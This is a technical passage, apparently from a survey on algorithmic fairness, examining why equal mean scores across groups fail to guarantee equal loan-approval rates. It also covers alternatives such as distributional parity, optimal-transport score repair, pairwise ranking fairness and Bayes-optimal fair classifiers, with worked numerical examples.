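Converting scores to another scale keeps applicants in order, so the decision gaps $D(t)$ stay the same and only the weights $g'(t)$ change. On the log-odds scale, every threshold has a weight of 1. On the probability scale, a threshold has the weight $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the bank's threshold and 0.007 at log-odds of 5 or −5. Averaging probabilities therefore gives more weight to thresholds near the bank's own, but case 1 shows that the gaps can still cancel. The indicator puts all the weight on a single threshold.

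Buyl and colleagues assume random decisions. Equal mean probabilities would then give both groups the same expected approval rate, which is 50% in case 1. The 40-point gap appears when the bank uses a threshold instead.

### The missing intercept

Lohaus and colleagues make the most influential criticism of the mean-score constraint in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. They object that the constraint ignores the intercept, that the theory offered in its support does not guarantee fair decisions, and that it has little effect on complex models.

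The intercept dropped out of the constraint for linear models above, and it does so for any other model too. Suppose the margin score is $f(x) = h(x) + b$, where $h$ is everything except the intercept. With $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ for the groups' averages of $h$,

$$G(f) = (\bar h_A + b) - (\bar h_B + b) = \bar h_A - \bar h_B$$

The covariance is a fixed multiple of $G$, so it does not depend on $b$ either. For equal opportunity, the averages include only repayers, and $b$ cancels in the same way.

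The decisions, however, depend heavily on the intercept. Lohaus and colleagues illustrate this with 600 artificial points with two features, 150 for each combination of group and label. They train a linear classifier with the mean-score constraint, then shift its decision boundary without rotating it. The shift changes the decision gap but not the mean-score gap. When they plot both gaps over a range of slopes and intercepts, the decision gap varies with both, while its linear substitute, the mean-score gap, varies only with the slope. Padh and colleagues repeated the comparison on a similar artificial dataset and reached the same conclusion about the linear substitute.

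Lohaus and colleagues describe the distributions behind their points, so it is possible to calculate how much the intercept matters. Call their protected group A. Its negative examples have their centre at (2, −2), and its positive examples form two clusters around (3, −1) and (1, 4). Group B's positive examples have their centre at (2.5, 2.5) and its negative examples at (4.5, −1.5). If A's two positive clusters are equally large, the group means are (2, −0.25) and (3.5, 0.5). Among scores of the form $x_2 - a x_1 - c$, equal means then require $a = 0.5$ and place no condition on $c$. The approval rates are:

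| Value of c | Approved in A | Approved in B | Decision gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 43.4% | −17.9 |
| 1.25 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 22.4% | 6.6% | 15.8 |

All three classifiers meet the constraint exactly, but the first favours group B by 18 points and the last favours group A by 16. As $c$ increases, the bank becomes stricter and loses most of its approvals in group B, where the positive examples score 1.25 on average before $c$ is subtracted. Half of group A's positive examples score around 3.5 and remain above the threshold.

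The middle row follows from the equal mean scores. If the signed areas cancel, the decision gap must be positive at some thresholds and negative at others, unless it is zero everywhere. With continuous score distributions, it must then be zero at some threshold in between. So a model with equal mean scores always has some intercept that equalises approvals without approving or refusing everyone. The constraint does not help the bank find this intercept, which may be far stricter or more lenient than the bank wants.

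Only the prediction loss sets the intercept in training. In logistic regression with no penalty on the intercept, the best intercept makes the average predicted probability over all applicants equal to the share who repaid. Adding the mean-score constraint does not change this condition. If the bank later becomes stricter, for example because it expects a recession, the approval rates change again but the value of the constraint stays the same.

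On the probability scale, changing the intercept does affect the mean-score gap, because converting from log-odds compresses high and low scores more than middle ones. But the bank can also keep the probabilities and move the threshold, which does not appear in the formula for $G$ either. In case 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces approvals in group A from 80% to zero and leaves group B at 40%, while the mean scores stay equal.

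### A few extreme scores

A margin score has no upper limit, so a few very high scores can shift a group's mean substantially. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. The bank approves 750 in group A, where the mean margin score is 0.5, and 250 in group B, where it is −0.5, so the mean-score gap is 1. If ten people in group B whom the bank already approves each score 100 higher, the group's total rises by 1,000 and its mean by 1, which closes the gap. No decision changes, so the approval rates still differ by 50 percentage points.

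Training can favour such solutions because they barely reduce accuracy. With the logistic loss, a repayer with a margin score of 3 has a loss of 0.05. Raising the score to 103 brings the loss to practically zero, so the objective improves slightly if the ten people are repayers. Approving another 500 people in group B would increase the loss substantially, because it would give positive scores to many applicants who defaulted. The optimiser could equally lower the scores of ten defaulters in group A whom the bank already refuses.

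A linear model with a few features cannot easily do this, because the weights that raise ten scores also change everyone else's. A flexible model, such as one with a kernel that gives weight only to very similar applicants, can adjust individual scores almost independently. Lohaus and colleagues argue that complex models tend to change the margins of a few selected examples, which greatly improves the linear substitute but barely changes the true gap. In their test on census data, the tolerance had no effect on the decision gap unless they strongly penalised complexity. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't directly confirm it, because they plotted gaps and accuracies rather than individual scores.

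If they are right, the penalty on large weights determines how fair the model is. Raising ten scores by 100 takes large weights, and a strong penalty keeps the weights too small for that. The bank would then have to control fairness through a setting meant to prevent overfitting, and the fairness tolerance would have little effect.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact expression for the discrepancy. Subtracting the mean-score gap from the decision gap leaves

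$$\widehat{\mathrm{DDP}}(f) - G(f) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A}\big(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)>0] - f(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B}\big(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)>0] - f(x_i)\big)$$

The bracket is an applicant's contribution to the error. It is 0 for a margin score of 1, −99 for a score of 100, and 100 for a score of −100. Yao and colleagues call applicants far from the boundary "large margin points". The formula shows where the error comes from but does not limit its size, which depends on the scores that training produces. A surrogate with values between 0 and 1 keeps every contribution between −1 and 1.

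Extreme scores also make the mean-score gap unstable from one sample to the next. In the example, about 1% of group B's applicants score near 100. A new sample of 1,000 could easily contain seven or thirteen such people instead of ten, which would move group B's mean by 0.3 but its approval rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A model can therefore meet the constraint on the training data and miss it widely on new applicants. Yao and colleagues note that the variance of a surrogate gap is at most 1 if the surrogate's values are between 0 and 1. This is a weak limit, since a standard deviation of 1 would make the measure useless, but the variance has no limit for raw margin scores.

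An extreme value in the data can distort the constraint even for a linear model. In the two-feature example above, group A had mean income and savings of (1, 2) and group B had (0, 1), so equal mean scores required $w_1 + w_2 = 0$. Suppose group B has 100 applicants, and a clerk adds one more with an income of 0 and savings mistyped as 203. The group's mean savings rise from 1 to 3, the difference in means becomes (1, −1), and the constraint becomes $w_1 = w_2$. One typing error has changed the constraint on the weights used to score every applicant. By comparison, one person's decision can change the group's approval rate by at most one percentage point.

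Bendekgey and Sudderth show the effect in an experiment. On an artificial dataset with two features, mostly between 0 and 15, an unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.89 and a decision gap of 0.33. They then penalised the mean-score gap and searched for a penalty weight that brought the decision gap down to 0.03, which reduced the accuracy to 0.74. Next they added one point at (1000, 1000), with a positive label, to the disadvantaged group. The unconstrained model classified it correctly and its boundary did not change. The penalised model still reached a decision gap of 0.03, but its accuracy fell to 0.53. The added point lowered accuracy instead of widening the decision gap because the search adjusted the penalty until the decisions were nearly equal. A developer who checked only the mean scores would not know whether the decisions were nearly equal.

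### A condition for the two gaps to agree

Donini and colleagues anticipated the problem and gave a condition under which equal mean scores do imply nearly equal decisions. Their result concerns equal opportunity, so all averages below are over repayers. Let $\operatorname{sign} f(x)$ be 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. The condition is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g\in\{A,B\}}\left|\frac{1}{n_g^+}\sum_{\substack{i:\,s_i=g\\ y_i=1}}\big(\operatorname{sign} f(x_i) - f(x_i)\big)\right| \le \hat\Delta$$

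If it holds, the decision gap satisfies

$$|\widehat{\mathrm{DEO}}(f)| \le \frac{1}{2}\,|G^+(f)| + \hat\Delta$$

where $G^+$ is the mean-score gap among repayers. The factor of one half comes from Donini and colleagues' linear loss, $(1 - yf(x))/2$.

To see why, start with a group in which the bank approves a share $r$ of the repayers. The average sign is $r - (1 - r) = 2r - 1$, so the difference in approval rates is half the difference in average signs. In each group, the average sign equals the average score plus an error $e$, the average of $\operatorname{sign} f - f$. Hence

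$$r_A - r_B = \frac{1}{2}G^+(f) + \frac{1}{2}(e_A - e_B)$$

The size of the last term is at most $\frac{1}{2}(|e_A| + |e_B|)$, which is the left-hand side of the condition.

The condition requires each group's mean score to be close to $2r - 1$. If the bank approves 80% of a group's repayers, their mean score should be about 0.6. This holds when scores cluster around 1 and −1. The loss used in support vector machines encourages such scores to some extent, because it penalises even correctly classified people if their margin is below 1, but it does not discourage scores far above 1.

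To apply the condition to the example with extreme scores, suppose that everyone in it is a repayer. At the start, approval rates of 75% and 25% correspond to average signs of 0.5 and −0.5. These are also the mean scores, so $\hat\Delta$ can be 0. The bound is half the mean-score gap of 1, or 0.5, which equals the decision gap. Raising ten scores by 100 closes the mean-score gap without changing any decision. It also puts group B's mean score 1 above its average sign, so $\hat\Delta$ has to be at least 0.5, and the bound remains 0.5.

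Donini and colleagues calculated $\hat\Delta$ for five real datasets and found values between 0.03 and 0.06. The datasets cover heart arrhythmia, criminal reoffending, income, credit risk and drug use. They conclude that the condition is reasonable in practice. On the credit data, they also varied two settings of a kernel model and judged their approximation similar to the true gap. Since they trained with zero tolerance, a $\hat\Delta$ of 0.06 means approval rates among repayers differ by at most about 6 percentage points.

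That limit applies only to the people on whom the bank computes $\hat\Delta$. For the drug data $\hat\Delta$ was 0.03, but the average gap on test data was between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the version of the method. Donini and colleagues prove separately that, with high probability, a gap measured in the training sample is close to the gap in the whole population, and the difference shrinks as the number of repayers in each group grows. Their theorem covers the gap in whatever loss the constraint uses, so more data makes the sample's mean-score gap a better guide to the population's, but doesn't make either gap a better guide to decisions.

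Lohaus and colleagues object that the condition does not work as a guarantee. It contains the sign function, so it is not convex, and adding it to the training problem would bring back the difficulty that the linear substitute was meant to avoid. Donini and colleagues therefore check it only after training. By then, a bank with a list of past repayers can count the model's approvals in each group and calculate the true gap, so an upper limit on that gap is no longer useful. Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, measures the decision gap repeatedly while it adjusts the penalty weight.

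To rely on the mean-score constraint before knowing which model it will get, the bank would need a class of models in which $\hat\Delta$ is small for every member. Lohaus and colleagues say it is not clear whether such a class exists. Linear models are unlikely to provide one. Multiplying a linear model's weights and intercept by 0.001 leaves every applicant's decision unchanged but makes the mean-score gap a thousand times smaller. If the condition also holds for this scaled-down model, the bound implies that its decision gap is at most slightly more than $\hat\Delta$. The original model makes the same decisions, so its gap is equally small. Some classes, such as those defined by an upper limit on the weights, contain scaled-down copies of all their members. If $\hat\Delta$ were small for every model in such a class, all the models would already treat repayers almost equally, including the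 one the bank would have trained without a fairness constraint.

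## When the mean or the whole distribution of scores is the right target

The objections to the mean-score constraint depend on the bank comparing each score with one fixed threshold. Scores have other uses, and for some of them the mean is the right quantity to equalise.

### Decisions drawn at random

Suppose the bank draws its decisions at random, as Buyl and colleagues assume, and approves each applicant with a probability equal to their probability score. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the bank approves applicant $i$ and 0 if it refuses. The expected value of $d_i$ is then $f(x_i)$, and because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations,

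$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A} d_i - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B} d_i\right] = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i:\,s_i=A} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i:\,s_i=B} f(x_i) = G(f)$$

The mean-score gap therefore equals the expected decision gap, whatever the score distributions. The same result holds for equal opportunity when the sums include only repayers. A tolerance of 0.05 now limits the gap in expected approval rates to five percentage points, which it did not guarantee when the bank used a threshold.

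The actual gap still varies between rounds of draws. In case 1 above, where both groups have a mean score of 0.5, the gap's standard deviation is 26 percentage points with five applicants per group. With 500 per group and the same mix of scores, it falls to 2.6 points.

The result holds only for probability scores, and with those scores the constraint is not convex, even in logistic regression. The exact version therefore lacks the computational advantage that made the mean-score constraint popular.

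In an appendix, Buyl and colleagues call random draws a middle ground between constraining raw scores and constraining hard decisions. They note that the draws add noise to the decision, which may be unwanted, and that organisations may apply a hard threshold to the scores anyway. For that case they suggest a steeper curve than the logistic function, which imitates the threshold more closely but gives a weaker gradient. They compute fairness violations from the probability scores, so their experiments don't show how much a threshold would matter.

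The noise also means that two applicants with identical records can get different answers, and that someone with a score of 0.4 who applies three times has a 78% chance of at least one approval. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues, 2022) avoids randomised predictors because people often see randomisation as problematic in decisions such as hiring. Randomisation also makes the bank's decisions less accurate. If 90% of applicants with a score of 0.9 repay, approving all of them is a mistake in 10% of cases. Approving a random 90% of them leads to mistakes in 18% of cases, half of them loans to defaulters and half refusals of people who would have repaid.

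### Scores used as amounts

A lender could also use the probability score to set an amount, such as a credit limit of \$10,000 times the score. In case 1, each group of five would then get \$25,000 of credit in total. If the aim is to give each group the same amount of credit per person, equal mean scores are the right requirement.

However, the constraint has to equalise the average of the amount itself. If the lender sets each limit at \$10,000 times the square of the score, the same two groups get average limits of \$2,900 and \$3,660, although their mean scores are equal.

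A mean also doesn't measure how a group's total is divided among its members. With limits proportional to scores, the middle applicant gets \$6,000 in group A and \$4,000 in group B. For prices, the extremes can matter more than the average. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that an exorbitant interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default, and low rates for other members of the group don't undo that.

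Anyone who objects to such differences needs the whole distribution of amounts to be equal across groups. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) requires this of predicted salaries and looks for the prediction with the lowest squared error among those that are independent of group. In insurance, *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) distinguishes weak from strong demographic parity, and the strong form also requires identical distributions.

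### Scores used as risk estimates

Judges and doctors often receive a score as an estimate of risk and then make the decision themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out three conditions for such scores:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share $v$ of the people with score $v$ are true positives.
- Balance for the positive class: true positives have the same average score in both groups.
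- Balance for the negative class: true negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are mean-score constraints on the probability scale. Donini and colleagues impose balance for the positive class on margin scores instead, and the two conditions together are the mean-score counterpart of equalised odds. Both featured in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the critics showed that COMPAS violated both conditions, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated.

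Both sides could be right because the three conditions are rarely compatible. Take the bank with repayment rates of 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Calibration implies that each group's mean score equals its repayment rate. Let $y$ be the average score of repayers and $x$ that of defaulters. Balance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups, so

$$0.8y + 0.2x = 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5$$

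The only solution is $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They also prove an approximate version, so allowing small violations of the conditions does not remove the conflict.

The example also shows why equal means over all applicants are a poor requirement for risk estimates. Calibrated scores must average 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. To close this gap, a bank has to understate the chances of repayment in group A, overstate them in group B, or both. Kleinberg and colleagues say that in risk assessment, equal averages over everyone are often "neither feasible nor desirable".

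Balance, like any other condition on means, does not guarantee equal decision rates when a judge or loan officer applies a threshold to the scores. For example, if all ten applicants in case 1 repay their loans, balance for the positive class holds, but the approval rates at a threshold of 0.5 are still unequal.

### Thresholds that vary

Sometimes nobody knows the threshold when the model is trained. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) notes, as part of its motivation, that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or no, because such tools limit their autonomy, and prefer scores that leave the decision to them. Even a bank with a single threshold may change it when the economy changes. *AdapFair* (2024) adds that a threshold that gives groups equal approval rates on one dataset may give them unequal rates on another.

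Distributional parity deals with this by requiring equal rates at every threshold. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, measure departures from it by the average size of the decision gap:

$$U(f) = \int_0^1 |D(t)|\,dt$$

Distributional parity holds when $U(f) = 0$. The mean-score gap $G$ is the same integral without the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel in $G$ but add up in $U$. In case 1, $G$ is 0 but $U$ is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.24. For equal opportunity, $D(t)$ is the gap in approval rates among repayers.

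There is a quicker way to compute $U$ when the groups are equally large. Rank the applicants within each group and compare those with the same rank:

| Rank | Score in A | Score in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The differences average 0, and their absolute values average 0.24. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) prove in general that, for approval rates, $U$ equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. They also show that this distance measures how many decisions would change. Moving a score from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the outcome at 30% of thresholds, so if group A's scores were moved in this way to match group B's and the bank picked its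 threshold at random, 24% of group A's decisions would change on average.

Distributional parity is unnecessarily strict for a bank whose threshold will stay at 0.5. In case 2, approval rates are equal at that threshold, but $U$ is 0.40. A small positive $U$ also does not guarantee a small gap at the threshold the bank uses. In the earlier example where the bank approved 99% of one group and nobody in the other, $U$ is only 0.004, because the large gap covers a narrow range of thresholds. If the bank knows the approximate range its threshold will fall in, it could average the gap over that range instead, or limit the largest gap.

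### Repairing the distributions

A bank can equalise score distributions without retraining its model. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use a method called geometric repair, which relies on optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. To repair an applicant's score, the bank finds their rank within their own group, looks up the scores at that rank in both groups, and averages the two, weighted by group size. For group A,

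$$f^*(x) = \rho_A F_A^{-1}(q) + \rho_B F_B^{-1}(q), \qquad q = F_A(f(x))$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the groups' shares of all applicants, $F_A(f(x))$ is the share of group A with lower scores, and $F_A^{-1}$ and $F_B^{-1}$ give the score at a given rank. The method assumes that there are no ties. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues apply it to probability scores, but the arithmetic is the same for the margin scores of the ten applicants used earlier:

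| Rank | Score in A | Score in B | Repaired score in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.55 |
| 5 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

Both groups now have the same five scores, so their approval rates are equal at every threshold. The shared distribution is a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of distributions. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* shows that applying this map to the best unconstrained prediction gives the lowest squared error possible under distributional parity. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) describes the most accurate fair regressor in the same way.

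The repair keeps the order of applicants within each group but can reverse it between groups. It raises the best applicant in B from 0.9 to 1.45 and lowers the second-best in A from 1.2 to 0.7. The bank also has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which raises the problem of disparate treatment.

The bank can also stop part of the way, using $(1-\theta)f + \theta f^*$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. For approval rates, this reduces $U$ by the fraction $\theta$, but it does not reduce the gap at each threshold by the same fraction. In the table, the third applicant in B gets a loan only if their score rises from −0.4 to above 0, which requires $\theta$ to exceed 0.89. Until then, the decision gap stays at 0.2.

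For equal opportunity, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues search for the $\theta$ that gives the smallest average gap among true positives. They tested this on a logistic regression that predicts whether people earn more than \$50,000, with race as the protected attribute. The last column below is the chance that a random high earner scores above a random low earner:

| Model | Average gap over thresholds | Largest gap | Chance of correct order |
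|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.219 | 0.430 | 0.834 |
| Full repair, Jiang and colleagues' version | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.800 |
| Repair with the best θ, about 0.73 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.816 |

Partial repair did better than full repair because full repair equalises the scores of all applicants, which is not the same as equalising those of the true positives. The method was less effective on another income dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and equalised odds as the goal, where it reduced the average gap only from 0.035 to 0.032.

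Jiang and colleagues show that equalising positive rates at one threshold can increase the average disparity across all thresholds. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, with five age groups, they added a constant to each group's scores to equalise positive rates at a threshold of 0.5. This cut the total disparity at that threshold from 0.135 to 0.018, but the disparity averaged over all thresholds, summed over pairs of groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.06. Their version of the repair reduced the average disparity to 0.06, and the error rate at the 0.5 threshold rose only from 9.4% to 10.0%.

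The error rate rose more on other data. On income data with four groups defined by race and sex, the repair cut the all-threshold disparity from 0.81 to 0.04 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 17.4%. When the task was to predict which American communities have high crime, the repair raised the error rate from 11.6% to 32.1%. High crime means the top 30% of communities, so a model that labels every community low-crime would have about the same error rate.

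Equal distributions can also conceal unfairness within the groups. Two groups of students could have the same distribution of predicted grades even if the most able students in one group get its lowest predictions. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, therefore repair scores separately at each level of ability, ranking each student among students of the same group and similar ability. This requires a measure of ability that the bias in the data has not distorted. They assume that ability is a known function of the observed features and group membership, which will often be hard to justify.

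### Limiting the gap at every threshold in training

Agarwal and colleagues build the requirement into training. For each group $a$ they require

$$\left|P[f(x) \ge z \mid s=a] - P[f(x) \ge z]\right| \le \varepsilon_a \quad\text{for every threshold } z$$

This limits the largest gap between two groups' approval rates across thresholds, instead of the average gap. The rates can differ by at most $\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$ at any threshold, so if scores run from 0 to 1, the groups' mean scores can't differ by more than that either.

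The target can be continuous, such as a student's grade average. There are infinitely many thresholds, so the method first rounds predictions down to a grid, with 40 points in the experiments. For each person and grid point, it creates a yes-or-no classification example about whether the prediction should reach that point. A yes is assigned the change in prediction loss from moving past the point. Adding up these changes over all the points that a prediction reaches gives its loss, apart from a constant.

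Training then alternates between two steps. The first increases the weight on the groups and thresholds where the gap exceeds its limit, and the second fits an ordinary model, with no fairness constraint, to the reweighted examples. This produces a collection of models, and the bank picks one at random for each prediction, so identical applicants can again get different scores.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the excess loss and excess unfairness shrink as the data grows. The proof assumes that the second step finds the best model each time, which is a hard problem for classification, so their implementation minimises a convex loss instead. The expanded dataset is 40 times as large as the original, so they used this version only on small datasets and faster heuristics for the rest.

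On law school grades and community crime rates, they compared their method with a linear regression whose predictions have zero correlation with group membership. With two groups, this is the mean-score constraint at zero tolerance. Their method achieved better combinations of prediction loss and largest gap. But on income data, a method that constrained decisions at only one threshold did slightly better than theirs, even on the largest gap over all thresholds. They attribute this to their heuristics.

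### Rankings

An employer who interviews candidates in order of score cares about their ranking. Pairwise demographic parity requires that a random member of group A outrank a random member of group B as often as the reverse.

Pairwise equal opportunity compares two candidates from different groups who differ in qualifications. It requires the better-qualified candidate to have the same chance of ranking higher whichever group they belong to. Both conditions depend only on the order of the scores, so extreme values don't affect them, and neither does expressing the scores as log-odds or probabilities.

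Pairwise fairness constraints do not ensure that thresholded decisions are fair. In case 1 there are 25 pairs with one applicant from each group. Group A's applicant scores higher in 12, group B's in 12, and one pair is tied, so pairwise demographic parity holds. The approval rates at a threshold of 0.5 are still 80% and 40%. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that a scoring function with perfect pairwise demographic parity can violate demographic parity by up to 0.5 once thresholds turn the scores into classes. For pairwise equal opportunity, the violation can reach 1, the largest possible value. They therefore take fairness into account both when they train the scoring function and when they choose the thresholds.

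The requirement to impose thus depends on what happens to the score after the model has produced it:

| Use of the score | Matching requirement | Are equal mean scores enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a random approval | Equal mean probability scores, among all applicants or among repayers | Yes, in expectation |
| Amount or price | Equal mean amounts, or equal distributions if the spread matters | Only for the average, and only if the amount is proportional to the score |
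| Risk estimate for a human decision-maker | Calibration, or balance among true positives and true negatives | Only for balance, with the means taken within each class |
| Yes or no at one known threshold | Equal approval rates at that threshold | No |
| Yes or no at an unknown or changing threshold | Distributional parity | No |
| Ranking | Pairwise parity | No |

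## Setting the weight of a score penalty by the gap in decisions

Equal mean scores do not guarantee equal approval rates, but a bank can still use the mean-score gap as a penalty in training if it sets the penalty's weight by the gap in approval rates. This is reasonable because of the form that the most accurate fair classifier takes.

### The most accurate classifier under a decision penalty

Suppose the bank does not use group membership in its decisions. Among applicants with features $x$, let $\eta(x)$ be the share who would repay and $\bar\eta(x)$ the share who belong to group A. Let $\pi$ be group A's share of all applicants, which is also the average of $\bar\eta(x)$. The bank minimises

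$$P[\text{wrong decision}] + \mu\,\mathrm{DDP}(f)$$

where $\mu$ is the amount of accuracy it would give up to lower the decision gap by one unit.

The bank can solve this separately for each $x$. Approving these applicants is wrong for a share $1-\eta$ of them and refusing them is wrong for a share $\eta$, so approval changes their error rate by $1-2\eta$. Approval also raises group A's approval rate in proportion to $\bar\eta/\pi$ and group B's in proportion to $(1-\bar\eta)/(1-\pi)$. The difference between these is $(\bar\eta-\pi)/(\pi(1-\pi))$, so approval lowers the objective if

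$$1 - 2\eta(x) + \mu\,\frac{\bar\eta(x)-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)} < 0$$

With $\lambda = \mu/(2\pi(1-\pi))$ this becomes

$$\eta(x) - \lambda\big(\bar\eta(x) - \pi\big) > \tfrac12$$

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived a more general form of this rule that allows for unequal costs of the two kinds of mistake. Without a penalty, the bank approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. The penalty makes it stricter towards applicants whose features are more common in group A. Suppose two applicants each have a 60% chance of repaying, with $\pi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If 80% of people with the first applicant's features belong to group A, the left-hand side is 0.45 and the bank refuses. If 30% of people with the second applicant's features belong to group A, the left-hand side is 0.7 and the bank approves. The rule doesn't use an applicant's actual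 group, but it does depend on how well the features predict it.

If a bank may use group membership directly, $\bar\eta$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The rule then reduces to two thresholds on the chance of repayment, $0.5 + \lambda(1-\pi)$ for group A and $0.5 - \lambda\pi$ for group B. With equally large groups and $\lambda = 0.2$, these are 0.6 and 0.4.

For equal opportunity, both $\bar\eta$ and $\pi$ in the correction $\lambda(\bar\eta - \pi)$ now refer to group A's share among future repayers, and the whole correction is multiplied by the ratio of $\eta(x)$ to the overall repayment rate. Applicants who are almost certain to default therefore get almost no correction, since hardly any of them count towards the gap.

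Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, reach the same classifiers through the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful statistical tests. They prove that the decision gap never rises as $\lambda$ increases, and that the error rate never falls as $\lambda$ moves away from zero. A bank with a tolerance on the decision gap therefore minimises its error rate by using the $\lambda$ closest to zero that meets the tolerance. They also prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each one-point reduction in the permitted gap raises that error by at least as much as the one before.

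The total loss of accuracy depends on which applicants get a different decision. Changing the decision for applicants with features $x$, when the original decision was the more accurate one, raises their error rate by $|2\eta(x)-1|$. Averaging this over everyone whose decision changes gives the accuracy lost. The bank loses little accuracy if it can close the gap by changing decisions about borderline applicants. It loses a lot if the features that predict repayment also predict group membership, which Menon and Williamson describe as an alignment between $\eta$ and $\bar\eta$.

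### What the mean-score term gets right

Now suppose the bank trains by logistic regression and adds the covariance between score and group as a penalty, without taking its absolute value:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{-y f(x)})\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,f)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, and $s$ is 1 in group A and 0 in group B. The covariance is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the mean-score gap, so the penalty applies to the gap in mean log-odds. It contains no threshold and no term for approvals.

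Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, nevertheless prove that its solution makes the decisions of the most accurate classifier above, with the same $\lambda$. The proof for this case is short. If the model can give every $x$ its own score $t$, the bank can minimise the objective for each $x$ separately. The average loss there is $\eta\ln(1+e^{-t}) + (1-\eta)\ln(1+e^{t})$, which equals $\ln(1+e^t) - \eta t$. The covariance contributes $\lambda(\bar\eta-\pi)t$. The total is

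$$\ln(1+e^t) - S(x)\,t, \qquad S(x) = \eta(x) - \lambda\big(\bar\eta(x)-\pi\big)$$

The slope of this function is $1/(1+e^{-t}) - S(x)$. It is zero when the probability score $1/(1+e^{-t})$ equals $S(x)$, so $S(x)$ is the probability score that training produces. The bank approves if $S(x) > 0.5$, which is the rule Menon and Williamson derived.

The covariance penalty works here because it is linear. It changes the slope of the objective by the same amount, $\lambda(\bar\eta-\pi)$, whatever the applicant's score, including at 0, where the decision changes. The objective is convex in $t$, so its minimum is above 0 if its slope at 0, which is $0.5 - S(x)$, is negative. Lohaus and colleagues are right that the penalty does not account for the threshold, but the logistic loss does, because it fixes each score in relation to 0.

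Only the slopes at 0 matter for this argument, so it extends to other convex losses. Song and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions in terms of those slopes. One is that the loss and the penalty must match in steepness. The hinge loss is twice as steep at 0 as the logistic loss, so the bank has to double the covariance penalty to get the same decisions from a support vector machine at the same $\lambda$. If it doesn't, it still gets the decisions of a most accurate classifier, but for $\lambda/2$.

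For the logistic loss, Song and colleagues bound how far a nearly optimal model can be from the best decisions. In the terms used here, if the training objective is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, then the error rate plus $\mu$ times the decision gap is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ above its own lowest value. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, it is at most 0.1 above. This guarantee is loose, but the mean-score constraint had no guarantee of this kind.

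An earlier experiment fits the theory. Menon and Williamson estimated $\eta$ and $\bar\eta$ with two separate logistic regressions and combined them into the rule above, which lets a developer change $\lambda$ without retraining. On 10,000 artificial points, their method's trade-off between accuracy and the decision gap was close to that of Zafar and colleagues' covariance method. On German credit data, it was generally competitive and had lower error where the decisions were most equal.

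### The conditions, and the limit on λ

The result applies to a model that can use any function of the features as its score and is trained on the whole population. Ordinary logistic regression on income and savings can't usually represent $S(x)$, and a bank has only a sample of the population. With a restricted model, the penalty may lead to decisions that are less accurate than they could be with the same gap.

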